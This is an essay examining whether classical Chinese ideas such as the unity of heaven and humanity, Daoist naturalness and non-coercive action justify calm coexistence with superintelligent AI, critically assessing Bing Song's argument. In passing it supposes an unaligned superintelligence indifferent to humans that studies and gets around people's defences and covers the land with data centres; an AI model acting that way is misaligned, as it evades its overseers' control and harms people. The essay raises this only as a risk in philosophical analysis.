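# Unity of heaven and humanity and Daoist naturalness as foundations for human–AI symbiosis

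## The Chinese terms and the question put to them

Some Chinese philosophers and AI researchers argue that old Chinese ideas give people grounds for living alongside artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses them. One is the unity of heaven and humanity (*tian ren he yi*), the claim that human beings and heaven form, or should form, one whole. Two more come from Daoism, a tradition that draws on two books from about the fourth century BCE. Naturalness (*ziran*) means that nothing outside a thing makes it the way it is. Non-coercive action (*wuwei*) means acting without forcing things to fit one's own plan. These thinkers argue, roughly, that people in this tradition never saw themselves as masters of the universe, so they can share it with something cleverer than they are.

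A widely quoted version comes from Bing Song, director of the Berggruen Institute's China Center. Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* draws on Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism to explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than their Western counterparts. According to Noema's *The East Has A Philosophy For The Future*, the premise is that all three traditions accept non-anthropocentrism, the view that human beings are not the highest or only measure of value. Song adds that Daoist and Buddhist thought is full of other intelligent beings, most of them stronger and longer-lasting than humans, with whom people have to live. Big Think quotes that remark but also notes that early practitioners of these schools often criticized machines. The same tradition can therefore be used to welcome AI or to warn against it, depending largely on who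 quotes it and which parts they choose.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. If engineers manage to align a superintelligence, almost any philosophy of coexistence will do. Such a philosophy has to be useful in the harder case, where they have failed to align it or nobody can check its goals.

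### The two Daoist books

The *Laozi*, also known as the *Daodejing*, has about five thousand characters in 81 short chapters, much of it in rhyme. Tradition credits it to Laozi, the "Old Master", an archivist at the Zhou court and an older contemporary of Confucius (551–479 BCE). Few scholars outside China accept that story in full. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laozi*, scribes probably began recording sayings under Laozi's name in the second half of the fifth century BCE. The collections merged during the fourth century, and the text was fairly stable by the middle of the third. Eno (2010), in his student translation *Daodejing*, holds that Laozi never existed and that several very different authors and editors compiled the text over perhaps a hundred years.

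The firmest evidence for the date of the *Laozi* is a set of bamboo slips that archaeologists took from a tomb at Guodian, in central China, in 1993. The slips prove that at least parts of the text existed in writing by 300 BCE. Tradition dates the text to about 500 BCE, and *The Annotated Laozi* (2023) suggests, only half seriously, a date midway between the two.

The *Zhuangzi* is an anthology of several strands of Daoist thought, named after a thinker whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhuangzi (Chuang-Tzu, 369—298 B.C.E.)* places in the fourth century BCE. Some six hundred years later, the commentator Guo Xiang cut the collection from 52 chapters to the 33 that survive and grouped the first seven as the "Inner Chapters". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Zhuangzi attributes much of the book to unknown "students of Zhuangzi". Nobody at the time called himself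 a Daoist, and Eno notes that scholars grouped the two books into one school only long after the classical period.

For an argument about AI, the intended reader of the *Laozi* matters more than its date. Most of the book took shape while rival Chinese states were fighting larger and more frequent wars. Many of its chapters address a ruler, so its advice to hold back is very often meant for someone who commands an army. These chapters condemn aggressive war, cruel punishment and heavy taxes.

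### Heaven, earth and humanity

*Tian* is usually translated as "heaven", which is misleading because the word does not refer to a place where the dead go. Hamilton College's *What is 'Tian ren he yi' (天人合一)?* lists five senses of *tian* distinguished by Feng Youlan, a twentieth-century historian of Chinese philosophy. What "unity with heaven" would require of a person depends on which sense is meant, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

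| Sense of *tian* | Where it occurs | What unity with it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| The physical sky | The phrase *tiandi*, "heaven and earth", for the universe | Being part of the physical world, as everything is |
| A personal emperor of heaven | Older religious belief | Obeying a ruler |
| Destiny or fate | The phrase *tianming*, "heaven's decree" | Accepting what people cannot change |
| Nature | The philosopher Xunzi | Fitting in with natural processes |
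| The moral order of the universe | The *Constant Mean*, a Confucian classic | Living up to a moral standard |

The unity of heaven and humanity more easily supports a calm acceptance of superintelligence if *tian* means fate than if it means a moral order, because unity with a moral order might oblige people to stop a superintelligence that does wrong. A single book can use *tian* in more than one sense. Chapter 5 of the *Laozi* can be read as describing cosmic indifference, since heaven and earth "treat the things of the world as straw dogs", the figures that worshippers made for a sacrifice and then threw away. But chapter 79 suggests cosmic justice, because the way of heaven has no favourites and yet "always shifts to the good person".

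The word rests on a holistic cosmology, in which no part of the world stands outside the rest. Heaven, earth and humanity form a triad, and Hamilton College describes people as taking part, with heaven and earth, in transforming the universe. Dong Zhongshu, a Confucian official of the second century BCE, saw the triad in the written character for "king", 王. He read the three horizontal strokes as heaven, earth and humanity, and the vertical stroke as the king who joins them.

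Yin and yang explain how heaven, earth and humanity are related. On the reading that prevailed in traditional China, an original energy (*qi*) divides in two. The lighter part, yang, rises and forms heaven, while the heavier part, yin, settles and forms earth. A blend of both forms human beings. Chapter 42 of the *Laozi* hints at this when it describes all things as carrying yin on their backs and holding yang in their arms, although the full theory came later, under the Han dynasty (206 BCE–220 CE). Zhu, Mah and Cho (2026), in *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism*, stress that yin and yang depend on each other and turn into each other rather than being fixed opposites, so any state already holds the seed of its reverse.

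AI belongs to the whole, as everything does, but so did smallpox, and belonging has never kept one part of the world from destroying another. People therefore cannot infer from the cosmology alone how a superintelligence would treat them. The cosmology also gives human beings a higher place than the talk of non-anthropocentrism suggests. Chapter 25 of the *Laozi* lists the king as one of four great things, alongside the Dao, heaven and earth.

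### The Dao and what is so of itself

*Dao* first meant a road, then the right course, then a teaching that sets out the right course. In the Daoist books it is the way things run by themselves, which people do well to follow. The *Laozi* opens with a warning that no one can put the lasting Dao into words, and commentators have disagreed about it ever since. In the commentary attributed to Heshang Gong, the Dao is the source of a real energy that produces and sustains the cosmos, and each being receives its own endowment of that energy. Wang Bi (226–249 CE) took the Dao to be an insubstantial ground that thought requires, and held that what a being has from the Dao is whatever is genuine in it from the start. The dispute bears on whether a machine could share in the Dao, since it would seem to need an endowment of the Dao's energy on Heshang Gong's account but only an authentic nature on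 Wang Bi's.

Chapter 25 of the *Daodejing* connects the Dao with *ziran*. In the LibreTexts English version, people emulate earth, earth emulates heaven, heaven emulates the Dao, and "the Dao emulates spontaneity" (*ziran*). Zhu and colleagues quote another translation, in which the Dao models itself "on that which is naturally so". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *ziran* adds only that the Dao does not derive from anything and has no model. On this reading, the chain of emulation ends with the Dao, although both translations seem to put something above the Dao for it to copy.

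The two characters in *ziran* mean "self" and "so". Modern Chinese uses the same pair for "nature", as in "natural science", which causes confusion because the English word suggests a part of the world, such as forests, rivers and whatever else people have left alone. *Ziran* is a manner of being, so even a town can have it. In the *Laozi*, its order includes gods, spirits, the family and the king. Chapter 17 applies it to politics. The people know little more about the best ruler than that he exists, and when his work is done they say, "We did it of ourselves", where "of ourselves" translates *ziran*.

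*Ziran* is better read as "self-so" than as "nature." The question is then whether an AI is as it is of itself when engineers trained it to be that way, which is narrower and harder than asking whether AI is natural. A reader who takes *ziran* for "nature" may wrongly conclude that AI lies outside the Dao because it is artificial, or that it is as natural as a tree and deserves the same respect because it also came out of the universe.

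Alignment illustrates the difficulty because it shapes an AI from outside. In the Daoist view, deliberate efforts to "improve" people or things estrange them from what they inherently are. If an AI has a *ziran* of its own, aligning it looks like the interference that the *Laozi* deplores. If it has none, naturalness is no reason to leave it alone. Anyone who wants the tradition to support both respecting AI and making it safe has to resolve this dilemma, and the word *ziran* does not itself show how.

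### Acting without forcing

*Wuwei* literally means "non-action", but it allows a person to help things along. In chapter 64 of the *Laozi*, the sage, the book's model of a wise ruler, helps all things "to be as they are in themselves" and "dares not act". He avoids only acts that push a thing off its own course. *Ziran* describes the things themselves, and *wuwei* describes how a person deals with them.

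The same chapter gives advice about timing: "Deal with things before they occur; order things before they are disordered." Its reasons are that small things scatter easily and that a great tree grows from a tiny seed. Someone who wants to leave AI development to run its own course can cite the end of chapter 64. But the beginning gives at least as good a case for setting strict rules before the systems grow powerful, because a light touch at the start makes force unnecessary later.

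How much *wuwei* permits is less clear. Liu, whom Zhu and colleagues cite, gives three marks of it: not interfering when things run well, acting without selfish desire when action is necessary, and staying in line with the Dao throughout. The *Laozi* does not even rule out fighting, provided that the fighter takes no pleasure in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *wuwei* a general ethical orientation that does not prescribe what a person ought or ought not to do. Eno finds the *Laozi* extremely vague about practical advice.

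The best-known example of *wuwei* is in chapter 3 of the *Zhuangzi*, where a cook named Ding carves an ox. As Philopedia's *The Zhuangzi* retells it, his knife follows the animal's natural structure, so it moves without effort and never needs sharpening. Ding says he follows the Dao and doesn't credit his skill. The lord says that he has learned how to care for life from watching Ding.

The story of Ding is lovely, but it doesn't clearly support the gentle coexistence that people cite it for. Ding understands the ox so well that he can cut it to pieces easily, without damaging his knife. Going along with the grain of a thing is compatible with taking it apart. If a superintelligence understood people as Ding understands oxen, the ease with which it acted would not comfort them.

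### Symbiosis and *gongsheng*

"Symbiosis", in Chinese *gongsheng*, is the word most often used to express the hopeful conclusion. Heinrich Anton de Bary, a German microbiologist, introduced the biological term in 1878 as a neutral name for different organisms living together. It covers mutualism, in which both partners gain; commensalism, in which one gains and the other is neither helped nor harmed; and parasitism, in which one gains and the other is harmed, as with a tapeworm and its host.

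The Chinese word *gongsheng* joins *gong*, "together", to *sheng*, which means living, growing or giving life. Biologists in China use it to translate de Bary's term "symbiosis", but in general writing it has positive connotations. Song and Zhan (2024) write in *Gongsheng Across Contexts* that people in China and Japan regard *gongsheng* as a highly desirable way of thinking about society, whereas biological symbiosis expresses no value judgement. The contributors to their book therefore agreed to keep the Chinese word in English. Song and Zhan offer "co-becoming" as a rough equivalent, which for them implies that beings are embedded in one another and create one another.

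The word's warm connotations are also fairly new. The compound hardly occurs in the earliest classics. The *Scripture on Great Peace*, a Daoist work of the Han dynasty, uses it more than fifty times, for the growth or creation of things together. Song and Zhan also find it in an old medical text, in a warning that eating sheep's liver mixed with pepper ruins the organs. The compound's current use as a social ideal began in Japan, where the same two characters are read *kyōsei*, and Chinese scholars started to translate the Japanese debate in the mid-1990s. The ideas behind the word may well be ancient, as Song and Zhan argue in tracing it to the unity of heaven and humanity, but the slogan is only a few decades old.

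In Chinese writing on AI, *gongsheng* usually implies mutual benefit. It is plausible to forecast that people and AI will live together, but it is a much stronger claim that both will be better off. A writer who relies on the word to get from the first claim to the second has assumed what needed proof, and the mistake is easy to miss. The biology doesn't supply that proof. Song and Zhan emphasize the work of the biologist Lynn Margulis, who showed that complex cells arose when one simple cell came to live inside another. That partnership has been hugely successful, but the descendants of the inner cell are now components of the outer one and can't live on their own.

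### Five questions

Vague terms and widely quoted passages make it easy to reach a conclusion first and find an ancient authority for it afterwards. Five questions help to distinguish arguments that the tradition supports from those that only quote it.

1. What does the cited passage mean in its setting? By one count the *Laozi* has attracted some seven hundred commentaries, and Du Daojian (1237–1318) was already remarking that the Dao takes a different form each time it comes into the world. A modern writer can find nearly anything in it, so the original sense has to act as a check.

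2. Does the argument place AI with heaven, with human artifice, or among beings that have a nature of their own? People should defer to heaven, may restrain an artefact, and perhaps owe some respect to a fellow being. Song's essay in Noema holds that AI is not a "natural" development, and that respect for natural ways of life should guide and sometimes suppress it. Yet in a passage that Di Toro quotes, Song also wants basic values to speak to other forms of being, perhaps even "conscious" machines.

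3. Who has to yield or refrain, people or AI? In chapter 64 of the *Laozi* it is the sage, who holds the power. If AI becomes the stronger party, the advice passes to the AI, and people have no assurance that it will follow it.

4. Would the argument stand without the tradition? Many sensible proposals about AI, such as acting early or keeping human ambitions modest, need no Chinese philosophy. Where a writer could strike out the classical terms and lose nothing, the terms are ornament, though the proposal may still be a good one.

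5. Does the argument hold if the AI is stronger than people and indifferent to them? Such an AI need not hate anyone. It would simply give human interests no weight, and an argument that relies on its goodwill, or on its need for human partners, fails at that point.

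## What "unity of heaven and humanity" has meant

The four-character phrase *tian ren he yi* came late, though people who quote it tend to treat it as one of the oldest ideas in China. Fan He (2022), in *How heaven and humanity are united as one*, finds it in no text from the Warring States period (475–221 BCE), when the classical schools took shape, or from the Han dynasty, and identifies Zhang Zai (1020–1077), a Confucian of the Song dynasty, as the first person to use it as a term. Huang and Zhao (2026), in *Daoist Unique Pursuit of Tianren Heyi*, date it to the later Han instead, but quote no passage from that time. Either way, the phrase does not appear in the *Laozi* or the *Zhuangzi*, and its first users were Confucians.

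Fan He accepts that an idea can exist before anyone names it, but this idea is hard to identify because there are many ways of being one. Fan He quotes the philosopher P. J. Ivanhoe, who lists five. They range from strict identity, as with Clark Kent and Superman, through an arm's place in a body and a species' place in an ecosystem, to membership of a club. Fan He argues that heaven and humanity can't be strictly identical, so they must be one in some particular respect and differ in others. Thinkers who believed in the unity disagreed about which respect, and Xunzi thought that people should attend to the difference between heaven and humanity instead.

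### Xunzi keeps them apart

Xunzi was among the leading Confucians of the third century BCE. Seiwert, in *Xunzi*, calls his outlook a rational naturalism, in which *tian* means the natural world and is indifferent to human morality. Xunzi's essay on *tian* begins with the claim that heaven's course is constant, whether a good king or a tyrant rules. The sun, moon and seasons were the same under Yu, who brought order, and Jie, who brought chaos, so he argues that heaven cannot have caused the difference. A state that farms well and spends modestly will get through a drought, while a badly run state will starve even without one. Xunzi reserves the title "Perfect Man" for someone who understands "the division between Nature and mankind".

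Xunzi dismissed omens. He thought people might marvel when stars fall or trees groan, but should fear only what he calls "monstrosities among men", such as careless ploughing, unfair government, and grain so expensive that the dead lie along the roads. In his view, if people pray for rain and it comes, it would have come anyway. Educated people perform the ceremony because it suits the occasion, and only the common people believe it brings rain.

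Xunzi writes that people can "form a triad" with heaven and earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier article on Xunzi argues that he probably meant a division of labour, though some readers have taken the phrase to mean a mystical union. Heaven and earth do their part whatever people do, and the human part is to bring order to society. According to the encyclopedia's current article, *Xunzi*, he held that people should study heaven only as far as its regularities can serve them, as when farmers plant by the seasons. In a line that China Youth Daily reprints, Xunzi asks whether it would not be better to grasp what heaven provides and use it than to obey heaven and sing its praises.

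The Chinese thinker Xunzi set people apart from nature. Most Confucians from the Song dynasty onwards rejected him, largely because he taught that human nature is bad. The later preference for unity was therefore the outcome of a dispute among Chinese thinkers, not a view they had always shared.

### Dong Zhongshu and the ruler's conduct

Early in the Han dynasty, the statesman Lu Jia kept Xunzi's view that heaven has no will of its own, but added a mechanism that Xunzi would have disliked. In his account, bad government gives off bad *qi*, which causes disasters and freakish events. A ruler should therefore take a plague of wood-boring caterpillars as evidence of misrule and a warning. Dong Zhongshu, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likewise used *qi* to explain how people bring about their own fortune and misfortune.

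In the *Luxuriant Dew of the Spring and Autumn Annals*, which tradition credits to Dong, heaven has its own *qi* of joy and anger and a heart that feels sorrow and happiness. People have the same, so the two are one in kind. Another passage unites them through names, on the ground that things agree with their names and names agree with heaven. Fan He points out that the first unity is of feeling and the second is of language, and infers that nobody had yet settled on a common understanding.

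The theory fails as physics, since misgovernment doesn't emit anything that produces caterpillars. It is more interesting as politics, because it turns a drought or an eclipse, which Xunzi would have told people to prepare for or ignore, into a charge against the person with the most power. When something frightening appears, the ruler has to ask what the government did to cause it, so this version of unity gives nobody a reason to calmly accept whatever happens.

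### Zhang Zai and the *Western Inscription*

Zhang Zai used the four characters in a statement about moral effort. He wrote that Confucians reach sincerity through enlightenment and enlightenment through sincerity, and so heaven and humanity are one. "Sincerity" here means being wholly true to the moral nature that heaven gives to people. A person has to achieve this unity through study, unlike the unity Dong described, which exists because of what heaven and people are made of. Zhang added that becoming one with heaven does not mean neglecting what is human.

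Zhang's best-known work is a short essay, the *Western Inscription*, named after the west window of his lecture hall. It doesn't contain the phrase "unity of heaven and humanity", but modern writers often use it to explain the phrase. *Diagram of The Western Inscription* gives a translation with comments by the sixteenth-century Korean philosopher T'oegye. In the essay, heaven is the father, earth is the mother, and Zhang, "this tiny being", lives between them. He regards whatever fills the space between heaven and earth as his own body. All people come from the same womb as he does, and all creatures are his companions. The ruler is the eldest son of the family, and the sick, the widowed and the childless are Zhang's brothers, who have nobody else to turn to.

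The second half is about duty and is much sterner. Zhang holds that people should serve heaven and earth as a good son serves his parents. His models include Shen-sheng, who killed himself rather than flee from a false charge of trying to poison his father, and Po-ch'i, who accepted the banishment his stepmother had engineered. Zhang writes that good fortune enriches life and that poverty and grief discipline it, and he ends by promising to serve while alive and be at peace in death.

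Even sympathetic readers had doubts about the essay. Yang Shi, a pupil of the philosophers Cheng Hao and Cheng Yi, feared that it came too close to Mozi, who had taught that people should care for everyone equally. Cheng Yi replied that "principle is one but its manifestations are diverse". He meant that everything shares a single origin, yet each person owes most to his own parents, less to strangers, and less again to other creatures. This became the standard reading, in which belonging to the one family does not imply equal standing within it.

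Cheng Hao objected to Zhang Zai's phrase "unity of heaven and humanity" because it suggests that the two were once separate, and he argued that they never were. Tang and Li (2024), in *Analysis of the relationship between heaven and man in Neo-Confucianism*, compare this objection with the view of Zhang Dainian, a modern historian of Chinese philosophy, that *heyi* ("uniting as one") does not deny distinctions and means only that two opposed sides are inseparable. Cheng Hao's objection is surprising because Zhang Zai's thought reached later generations mainly through Cheng Hao, his brother and their successor Zhu Xi, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Zhang Zai.

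Wang Yangming (1472–1529) took the idea of one body furthest. Hamilton College's *Neo-Confucianism* reproduces a passage in which he says that the great person regards heaven, earth and all things as one body, while the small person sees separate bodies and divides them into "you" and "me". But he also held that this unity reaches its finest point in "the clear intelligence of the human mind", which is hard to reconcile with Bing Song's premise that the Chinese traditions do not make human beings the measure of value.

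### How the phrase became a national virtue

Chinese writers used the phrase more often after Zhang Zai, but they did not agree on what it meant. Fan He, drawing on a survey by the philosopher Liu Xiaogan, counts at least 330 uses in texts of the Yuan, Ming and Qing dynasties, from the thirteenth century to the early twentieth. Some meant that heaven and people share natural laws, others that they share moral principles. Liu found no philosopher in that period who built a system on the phrase.

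The phrase *tian ren he yi* became famous in the twentieth century, when Chinese intellectuals were arguing about whether their tradition was worth keeping. After the May Fourth Movement of 1919, a growing number of them called the tradition an obstacle to modernization. Its defenders looked for something China could offer the world, and several chose *tian ren he yi*, though they interpreted it differently. For Jin Yuelin, it meant that the difference between subject and object disappears. For Qian Mu, it joined heaven's decree to human life. Ji Xianlin took it to mean harmony between people and nature. Fan He credits their advocacy with making the phrase popular among scholars and the general public.

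Lu Guolong (*Daoist Philosophy*, 2007) is a more recent defender of the idea. He treats unity as the natural condition of Chinese thought, shared by Confucians and Daoists, and proposes it as a remedy for the modern West's split between technology and human values. Huang and Zhao object that Lu presents an idea with a long history of dispute as a fixed virtue.

Their main evidence is an old story that praises keeping gods and people apart. In the *Discourses of the States*, a collection of early speeches, an official named Guan Shefu says that gods and people originally kept to their own realms, but later mixed, and disaster followed. The legendary ruler Zhuanxu restored order by putting one minister in charge of heaven and the spirits and another in charge of earth and the people, which ended contact between the two. The oracle bones of the Shang dynasty, the earliest Chinese writing, are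 consistent with this separation. People could not sacrifice to the high god directly. They made offerings to their dead ancestors, who might visit him as guests and appeal to him on behalf of the living.

Huang and Zhao describe four "transgressions" in which people crossed that boundary. In the late Shang, kings began to give the high god's title, *di*, to their own dead forebears. Under the Zhou, heaven became the parent of humanity, and kings then claimed its mandate for themselves alone. The First Emperor, who died in 210 BCE, took a divine title while he was alive. In three of these cases, a ruler gained authority by narrowing the gap between heaven and himself.

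The authors' theology explains their use of the loaded word "transgression". They argue partly from Martin Luther and contrast God's revelation with human attempts to climb towards heaven. Guan Shefu's speech is also weak evidence about remote antiquity, since whoever composed it lived long after the events. But it is good evidence of what educated people in the classical period could believe. That weakens Lu's case, because if respected early writers could treat the separation of heaven and people as a blessing, unity was not a creed everybody shared from the start.

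The article is more constructive about the routes to unity. Lu had distinguished a Confucian route, which begins with family ties and moral teaching and works up towards heaven, from a Daoist one, which begins with the way of heaven and measures human life against it. Huang and Zhao largely accept this distinction but argue that the Daoist route also starts from below, because Daoists find heaven's way in the natural world. They add training of the body, which they regard as peculiar to Daoism. Some adepts refined elixirs, while others used breathing, meditation and the circulation of *qi*, on the theory that the body and the cosmos work in the same way. Both groups hoped to gain long life or immortality.

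### Fan He's alternative

The historian Yu Yingshi defends the unity of heaven and humanity as a "way of thinking" that runs through Chinese art, religion, politics and philosophy, whether or not anyone uses the four characters. Liu Xiaogan replies that no ancient Chinese thinker could avoid discussing heaven and earth, so almost every thought would qualify by Yu's standard. This objection is hard to answer, because readers cannot learn what Xunzi or Dong believed from a description that fits both.

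Fan He would rather start from *tong*, a word usually translated as "sameness" or "unity", which several early schools did use. Different things are *tong* when they share at least one feature, and they are one with respect to that feature. Each school had its own ideal of this kind:

- The Mohists, Mozi's followers, called theirs *shangtong*. Everyone conforms to the rank above, up to the Son of Heaven, and the whole society conforms to heaven, which wants people to care for and benefit one another.
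- The Confucian ideal was *datong*, a society in which people keep the rituals so easily that nobody feels them as a constraint. They look after other people's parents and children as well as their own, and leave their gates unbolted.
- Daoists wrote of *xuantong*. A person controls the breath, lets go of desires and emotions, and stops drawing distinctions, including the one between self and world and the one between right and wrong.

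The fullest account of *xuantong* is in the *Wenzi*, large parts of which may come from a Han dynasty book, so that account may be later than would suit Fan He's argument. The new word also remains ambiguous, since obedience, ritual and detachment are very different aims. Its advantage is that, by definition, a writer who uses it has to name the feature that heaven and people share, so a reader can check whether they share it.

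### The environmental precedent

Scholars applied the phrase to the environment before anyone applied it to AI. One of the more careful attempts is *Toward a New Relation Between Humanity and Nature* (1989) by Shu-hsien Liu, a neo-Confucian philosopher in Hong Kong. Liu starts from the fact that unlimited exploitation of nature endangers many forms of life, including people. The old idea implied that people should live in harmony with nature, but by the 1980s it seemed outmoded even in China.

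Liu reconstructs the unity of heaven and humanity from the *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination manual that later readers turned into philosophy. He finds four layers in the book, each with a different account of this unity. In the oldest, mystical layer, human and natural events run in parallel, which is why divination seemed to work. In the rational layer, the human mind can grasp something of how nature operates, as science has to assume. In the cosmological layer, values are grounded in how the world is and are more than personal preferences. In the ethical layer, people find within themselves the same creative source that is at work in the universe. Liu acknowledges that these are not one doctrine. He connects them using the German philosopher Ernst Cassirer's notion of functional unity, in which different things belong together because they serve a common task.

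Liu then argues that people began with a simple sense of belonging to nature, which science broke by treating nature in the abstract. In Liu's view, this abstraction was necessary, and China fell behind by refusing it. But abstractions cannot replace life, so people now need to recover the sense of an organic whole. Liu calls this a "rational faith" because science can neither prove nor contradict it.

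Liu says that traditional Chinese thought needs "radical reconstruction" before it can deal with modern problems, and that its heirs can recover its insight only by breaking its old limits. This is the best reply to Fan He. Traditions survive through reinterpretation, so Confucians can reasonably apply the idea to forests even though Zhang Zai was thinking about sincerity. But someone who has rebuilt an idea cannot also count its age in its favour. Liu's case rests on the observation that people depend on the nature they are destroying, which a reader who has never heard of the *Book of Changes* can accept.

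Critics have challenged the environmental reading on two grounds, the first of which is historical. Li Shen, whom Fan He cites, argues that the four characters never refer to a unity between people and nature in the texts where they occur. *An Eco-Ethical Interpretation of Confucian Tianren Heyi* (Yao 2014) defends an ecological reading but still finds two contradictory strands in the Confucian discussion, one centred on human beings and one on heaven. Supporters of a dam could therefore quote the human-centred strand, just as environmentalists could quote the other.

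The more damaging criticism is that belief in this unity did not protect the environment. Northern China had lost much of its forest, and its ecology had badly deteriorated, long before industry arrived. Yet according to Miller (2010), in *Humans Must Conquer Nature*, Daoists and Confucians broadly shared the belief that heaven, earth and humanity form one organic whole, and it underlay the state ideology of imperial China. *A ‘Confucian’ Challenge to Global Environmentalism* (2013) describes a failure to consider nature in statecraft as part of the Confucian legacy. Sterckx, a historian of early China, adds that scholars have mistaken prescriptions for descriptions. Farmers and commoners did not experience the land they worked as the cosmic unity that philosophers wrote about.

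People's failure to live up to the ideal does not refute it, just as thefts do not refute the commandment against theft. But the hopeful argument about AI often also relies on the claim that people raised on the ideal will follow it, since it credits Chinese culture with preparing people to share the world with something cleverer than they are. The environmental record is the closest test of that claim available, and the ideal had little effect there.

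Xiang Anling and Shen Yang add a word for intelligence to the phrase and apply it to AI rather than ecosystems, which also changes the argument behind it. Ji Xianlin argued for conservation on the grounds that people, plants and animals share one environment, so damage to it affects them all. People are the stronger party in that relationship, but their own survival gives them a reason for restraint. A superintelligence might need electricity and cooling but not clean air, harvests or, eventually, people. People could then depend on it without it depending on them. Tang and Li write of "symbiosis between humans and all things" in their ecological reading, and a writer on AI can easily borrow "symbiosis" without noticing that the mutual dependence behind it may be missing.

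### Where a made thing would fit

No classical author had to decide whether a manufactured mind belongs to the unity of heaven and humanity. The answer depends on what is supposed to unite them.

If *qi* is the feature that makes something part of the unity, then AI is part of it. In a text that the University of Würzburg publishes in Chinese and English, Zhang Zai regards *qi* as his body whether it gathers or scatters. *Confucian Cosmology and Ecological Ethics* describes *qi* as present in rocks as well as in birds and fish. On this view, a data centre also consists of *qi*, but consisting of *qi* doesn't indicate how a thing will behave.

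Wang Yangming's "one body" could also include a machine. He wrote that a humane person feels regret even at the sight of broken tiles and stones, and tiles are manufactured. But the regret is the person's, so it gives people a reason to treat an AI with some consideration, not to expect the same in return. *Xuantong* has a similar limit. An adept who has stopped drawing distinctions will not distinguish between what is born and what is made, but only the adept has changed. Someone who no longer separates right from wrong would also be poorly equipped to judge whether an AI's goals were acceptable.

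The Mohist version might suit a machine best, because Mohists compared their moral standards to a compass and a set square, and a machine could in principle conform to such standards. Whether it does is the alignment problem, and this kind of unity describes successful alignment but doesn't help anyone achieve it.

In Xunzi's framework, AI would fall outside any unity of heaven and humanity. It is a product of human effort, so people are responsible for it and cannot blame its harms on fate. A superintelligence might be as indifferent to human wishes as Xunzi's heaven, but it could also study people's defences and find ways around them, which his heaven does not do when people prepare for floods. His advice to prepare is therefore most useful before such a system exists.

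Dong's unity of feeling can include a machine only if the machine has joy and anger of its own. In his scheme, a dangerous AI looks more like the caterpillars, a freak event that the government must answer for. Zhang's unity through sincerity is as demanding, because it requires a moral nature that comes from heaven and a long effort to live up to it.

Zhang's family of heaven and earth may or may not include machines, depending partly on how one character is translated. Zhang calls every *wu* his companion. *Diagram of The Western Inscription* translates *wu* as "creatures", while the Hamilton College version has "things", which would include a machine. Zhu Xi's comment counts against including one. He writes that heaven and earth are father and mother to all living beings, and that among those with blood in their veins, each has a special affection for its own parents. A machine has no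 blood and no parents in his sense, and it need not have any of the affection on which Zhang's duties rest.

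## Bing Song on why Chinese philosophers fear AI less

Bing Song's 2020 essay in Noema grew out of workshops for AI scientists and Chinese philosophers that the Berggruen Institute's China Center ran for about eighteen months from late 2017. The workshops also led to a book, which a Chinese publisher issued in February 2020. The English edition, *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), has nine pieces by the philosophers. Song's introduction gives the essay's argument at greater length and names the people behind its main ideas.

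The date matters because the essay and the book both came out before ChatGPT. The best-known AI in China was then probably AlphaGo, a Google program that gave people little to fear because it only played Go. It defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched, according to Big Think.

Song thinks there has been "much less panic" in China than in the West about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. She attributes this to non-anthropocentrism, an acceptance of change and an emphasis on self-cultivation. But people can be calm for bad reasons, so her essay is reassuring only if these ideas justify the calm as well as explain it. Many Chinese philosophers do worry about other effects of technology, and fear that automation and data manipulation will erode free will and leave people without a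 purpose. Confucians are the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family duties at the centre of their ethics.

### The argument from non-anthropocentrism

Song's main argument has roughly four steps:

1. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place human beings at the top of the universe.
2. In these traditions, people have always lived with other beings, some of them more capable than people in certain ways.
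3. A very capable AI would be one more being of this kind.
4. Living with such an AI therefore need not end in disaster, and there is less reason to panic.

Chapter 25 of the *Laozi* and Wang Yangming both give human beings a higher place than step 1 allows. Even if step 1 is true, the argument breaks down before step 4, because step 1 is about how much human beings matter compared with everything else, while step 4 is about what will happen to them. For example, a hiker who regards bears as her equals is no safer from a hungry bear than one who looks down on them.

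In the introduction, Song concludes only that living with more capable beings "will not inevitably lead to an unimaginable dystopia". Most people who worry about superintelligence think the chance of disaster is too high, not that disaster is inevitable. Nothing in the four steps bears on how high that chance is.

A bolder reading of the argument is that losing control to AI would be no great loss, because people who never claimed to rule the universe have no supremacy to lose. Song writes that independent personhood and human agency matter less if human beings are only one form of existence among many. But most people mainly want a say in their own lives, such as where they live and how they bring up their children. They can give up any claim to supremacy and still object to losing that say. Non-anthropocentrism leaves room for this objection, because it holds that other interests count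 as well as human ones.

If anything, the doctrine implies that more is at stake. A superintelligence that covered the land with power stations and data centres would destroy forests and animals along with people, and a consistent non-anthropocentrist has to count the forests and animals as losses too.

Step 2 has a different weakness. If immortals and spirits do not exist, people have told stories about them but never lived with them. A closer precedent is a society meeting another that has much better weapons. China's defeat in the Opium Wars is an example, and it gives reason to worry.

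### "All things and I are one"

To support the idea that human beings are one with everything else, Song relies on a sentence from chapter 2 of the *Zhuangzi*, which her introduction quotes in James Legge's Victorian translation: "Heavens, Earth and I were produced together, and all things and I are one." The sentence is much stranger in context than on its own, where it reads like a creed of fellowship with the cosmos.

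Just before the line about heaven, earth and all things, Zhuangzi says that nothing in the world is bigger than the tip of an autumn hair, and that Mount Tai is small. He also says that nobody has lived longer than a child who died in infancy, and that Pengzu, who in legend lived for some eight hundred years, died young. Right after the line, he asks how anyone can say that everything is one if it already is. The one and the statement about it make two, those two and the one make three, and from there even an expert at calculation could never reach the end. The last chapter of the book attributes a similar claim, that heaven and earth are one body, to Hui Shi, a logician and Zhuangzi's favourite opponent. Zhuangzi may therefore be trying out a well-known paradox of his day rather than stating a doctrine of his own.

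The dead child makes it hard to take comfort about AI from this passage, because Zhuangzi erases the distinction between self and world in the same way that he erases the distinction between a long life and a short one. Someone who has stopped drawing such distinctions may be able to face a superintelligence calmly, but could face a plague just as calmly. For everyone else, the passage gives no reason to think AI is less dangerous than a plague.

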